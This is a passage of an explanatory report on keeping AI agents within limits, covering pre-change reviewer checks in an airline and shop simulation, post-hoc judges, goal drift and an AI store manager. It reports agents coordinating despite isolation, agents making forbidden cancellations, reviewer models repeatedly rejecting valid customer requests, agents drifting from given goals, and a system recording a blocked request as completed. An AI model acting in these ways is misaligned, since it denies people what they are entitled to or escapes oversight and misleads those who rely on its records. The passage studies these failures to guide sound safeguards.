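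Builders also need to check that agents stay separate in practice. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the July 2026 incident at the AI company Hugging Face and found that OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from one another had been coordinating.

### A check before the database changes

Some limits depend on the circumstances. An airline's agent needs the power to cancel bookings, so the airline can't simply take that power away, even though its policy allows only some cancellations. One solution is to have a second model check each change just before the database stores it. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) tested such checks with simulated customers of an airline and an online shop.

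The agents ran on GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, both from 2025. Each handled 90 tasks, 50 for the airline and 40 for the shop, under four conditions and three times in each, which makes 2,160 conversations. In one condition there was no check. In the other three, GPT-4.1 mini reviewed every change that the agent wanted to make:

1. In the mildest version, the system recorded the reviewer's objection and stored the change anyway.
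2. A stricter version sent the objection back to the agent, which could revise the change up to twice. The system then stored the last version, even if the reviewer still objected.
3. The full version blocked the change if the objection remained, ended the conversation and passed the case to a person.

Only the full version was an enforced limit. In the other two, a determined or careless agent could still get its way.

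Without any check, the agents made a forbidden change in 60 of 540 conversations, or 11.1%. Almost all of these were at the airline, where the rate was 19.3%, compared with 0.8% at the shop. The airline's rules require an agent to refuse in many situations, and the tasks include requests that would break those rules. In one, a customer asked to cancel a booking that didn't qualify for cancellation, and the agent cancelled it. Newer agents may well do better, so the rates are less useful than the comparison between conditions.

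The checks made no statistically significant difference. Im tested each combination of business and model separately, but when the paired results are added up, forbidden changes fell from 60 to 54 with the full version. The number of conversations in which the agent correctly made or withheld a change also fell, by 30. Since six more of the forbidden changes now counted as correct refusals, the agent must have made a change it was supposed to make in 36 fewer conversations. So for every forbidden change that the checks prevented, about six customers didn't get something they were entitled to. Chance could account for much of this, but the ratio is bad enough to justify testing such checks before relying on them.

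### Valid requests that the checks rejected

Im traced two of the failures at the shop in detail. In the first, a customer wanted to modify an order, which the policy allowed because the order was still pending. The reviewing model rejected the change five times, mostly on the grounds that nothing in the conversation confirmed the order's status. The agent had looked up the status, but the reviewer received only the first 800 characters of each message, and the status appeared at about character 950. The system blocked the change and ended the conversation.

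In the second case, a customer asked to cancel one order and return another. She had proved her identity early in the conversation. The reviewer normally saw the last 20 messages, but these were long, so the system had cut them to eight, which no longer included her proof of identity. After three rejections, the agent gave up. The system recorded no block and counted the conversation as completed, so a manager who counted only blocked requests would have missed it.

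Nearly 60% of the shop's database results were longer than 800 characters, compared with about 28% of the airline's. This may explain why the checks did worse at the shop, but Im did not measure how much of the difference came from the missing text. He also did not fix the fault and rerun the experiment, so it is unknown whether a reviewer with the full record would have prevented more forbidden changes.

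Missing context also caused the grant office's letter to the widow. But a reviewer with too little context can do more harm than a writer with too little, because it can block someone else's correct work.

### Who notices a forbidden change?

Companies that don't check changes beforehand often have a model read the conversation afterwards, and Im tried this too. Two people labelled 120 of the conversations without seeing any automatic verdict, and they confirmed 11 forbidden changes. GPT-4.1 mini, the model used as the judge, approved all 11. It gave the same verdict 98% of the time when it judged the same conversation twice, so repeating the question would not have exposed the mistakes.

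A much newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, approved six of the 11. With the policy document in its instructions, it caught all 11, but it also rejected 40 of the 55 conversations that people had judged fully correct. If an office sent every rejected conversation to an official, she would spend her time reviewing good work.

A simple rule did better, catching all 11 without using a model. It compared whether the task called for a change with whether the database had changed. But it relied on the benchmark to specify whether each task called for a change. Im suggests that companies could specify this for each type of request. That would work for requests for information, which should never change anything, but not for the cancellation, because only some passengers are allowed to cancel.

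For such requests, code would have to check the conditions themselves, such as the fare class or the time since booking, against the company's records. This would cover a good part of an airline's policy, but not conditions that need interpretation. Even Im's two annotators, reading the same policy, agreed in only 65% of cases at first on whether an agent had complied, and in 74% after discussing the criteria. The rule also doesn't detect errors in permitted changes. It missed 25 conversations in which the agent was right to change something but changed the wrong thing or made the change at the wrong time.

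### Drifting from the goal

An agent may follow its instructions at the start of a long task and gradually stop, which researchers call *goal drift*. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal in a simulated stock market and then pressured them to pursue a different one. The best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with additional supporting software, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (roughly 75,000 words) in the hardest test, but all the models drifted to some extent. As the record of a run grew longer, the models became more likely to continue patterns in it, and this tendency correlated with drift.

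*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that more recent models largely resisted such pressure when they worked on a task from the beginning. But when they took over from weaker agents that had already drifted, and could see those agents' records, many continued in the wrong direction. Of the models tested, only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently.

This matters wherever one agent continues another's work. In the grant office, the summarising agent had started ending its pages with "appears eligible". If the council installs a better model but gives it last month's summaries as examples, the new model may well do the same. The council could instead start every case with the written scope and the applicant's own documents. Cognition similarly found that its reviewing agent worked best without the coding agent's history. Leaving out the old record also loses useful discoveries, so someone has to decide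 which to write down separately.

Newer models are clearly better at staying on course in at least one long task. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515 over five runs, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. But the score is the final bank balance, so it doesn't show whether a model kept to the limits it was given.

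Luna's handling of its attendance policy suggests that a capable model can still fail to apply a rule in practice. Accounts differ on which model Luna ran on when it recommended the dismissal. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* names Claude Sonnet 4.6, while an Andon Labs post reproduced in Sakshi's *అందుకే.. ఏఐ ఎంత ఎదిగినా.. మనిషి అవసరమే!* names Opus 4.8 and adds that most models would have done the same. In a separate incident in July, when Luna ran on the newer Claude Fable 5, an employee warned that they would be half an hour late and then opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna logged this as "no issue", News Anyway reports.

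Petersson thinks a human manager would have dismissed the first employee much sooner. Luna's forgetfulness was probably kinder to that employee, but it also made Luna unpredictable, because months of reassurance gave no hint that the policy might one day lead to dismissal. The policy was in Luna's memory, but Luna would see it only if it searched for it. An ordinary timesheet program could compare every arrival with the policy and alert a manager after, say, the third late one. A person could then decide whether to give a warning, and the employee would learn early that lateness mattered.
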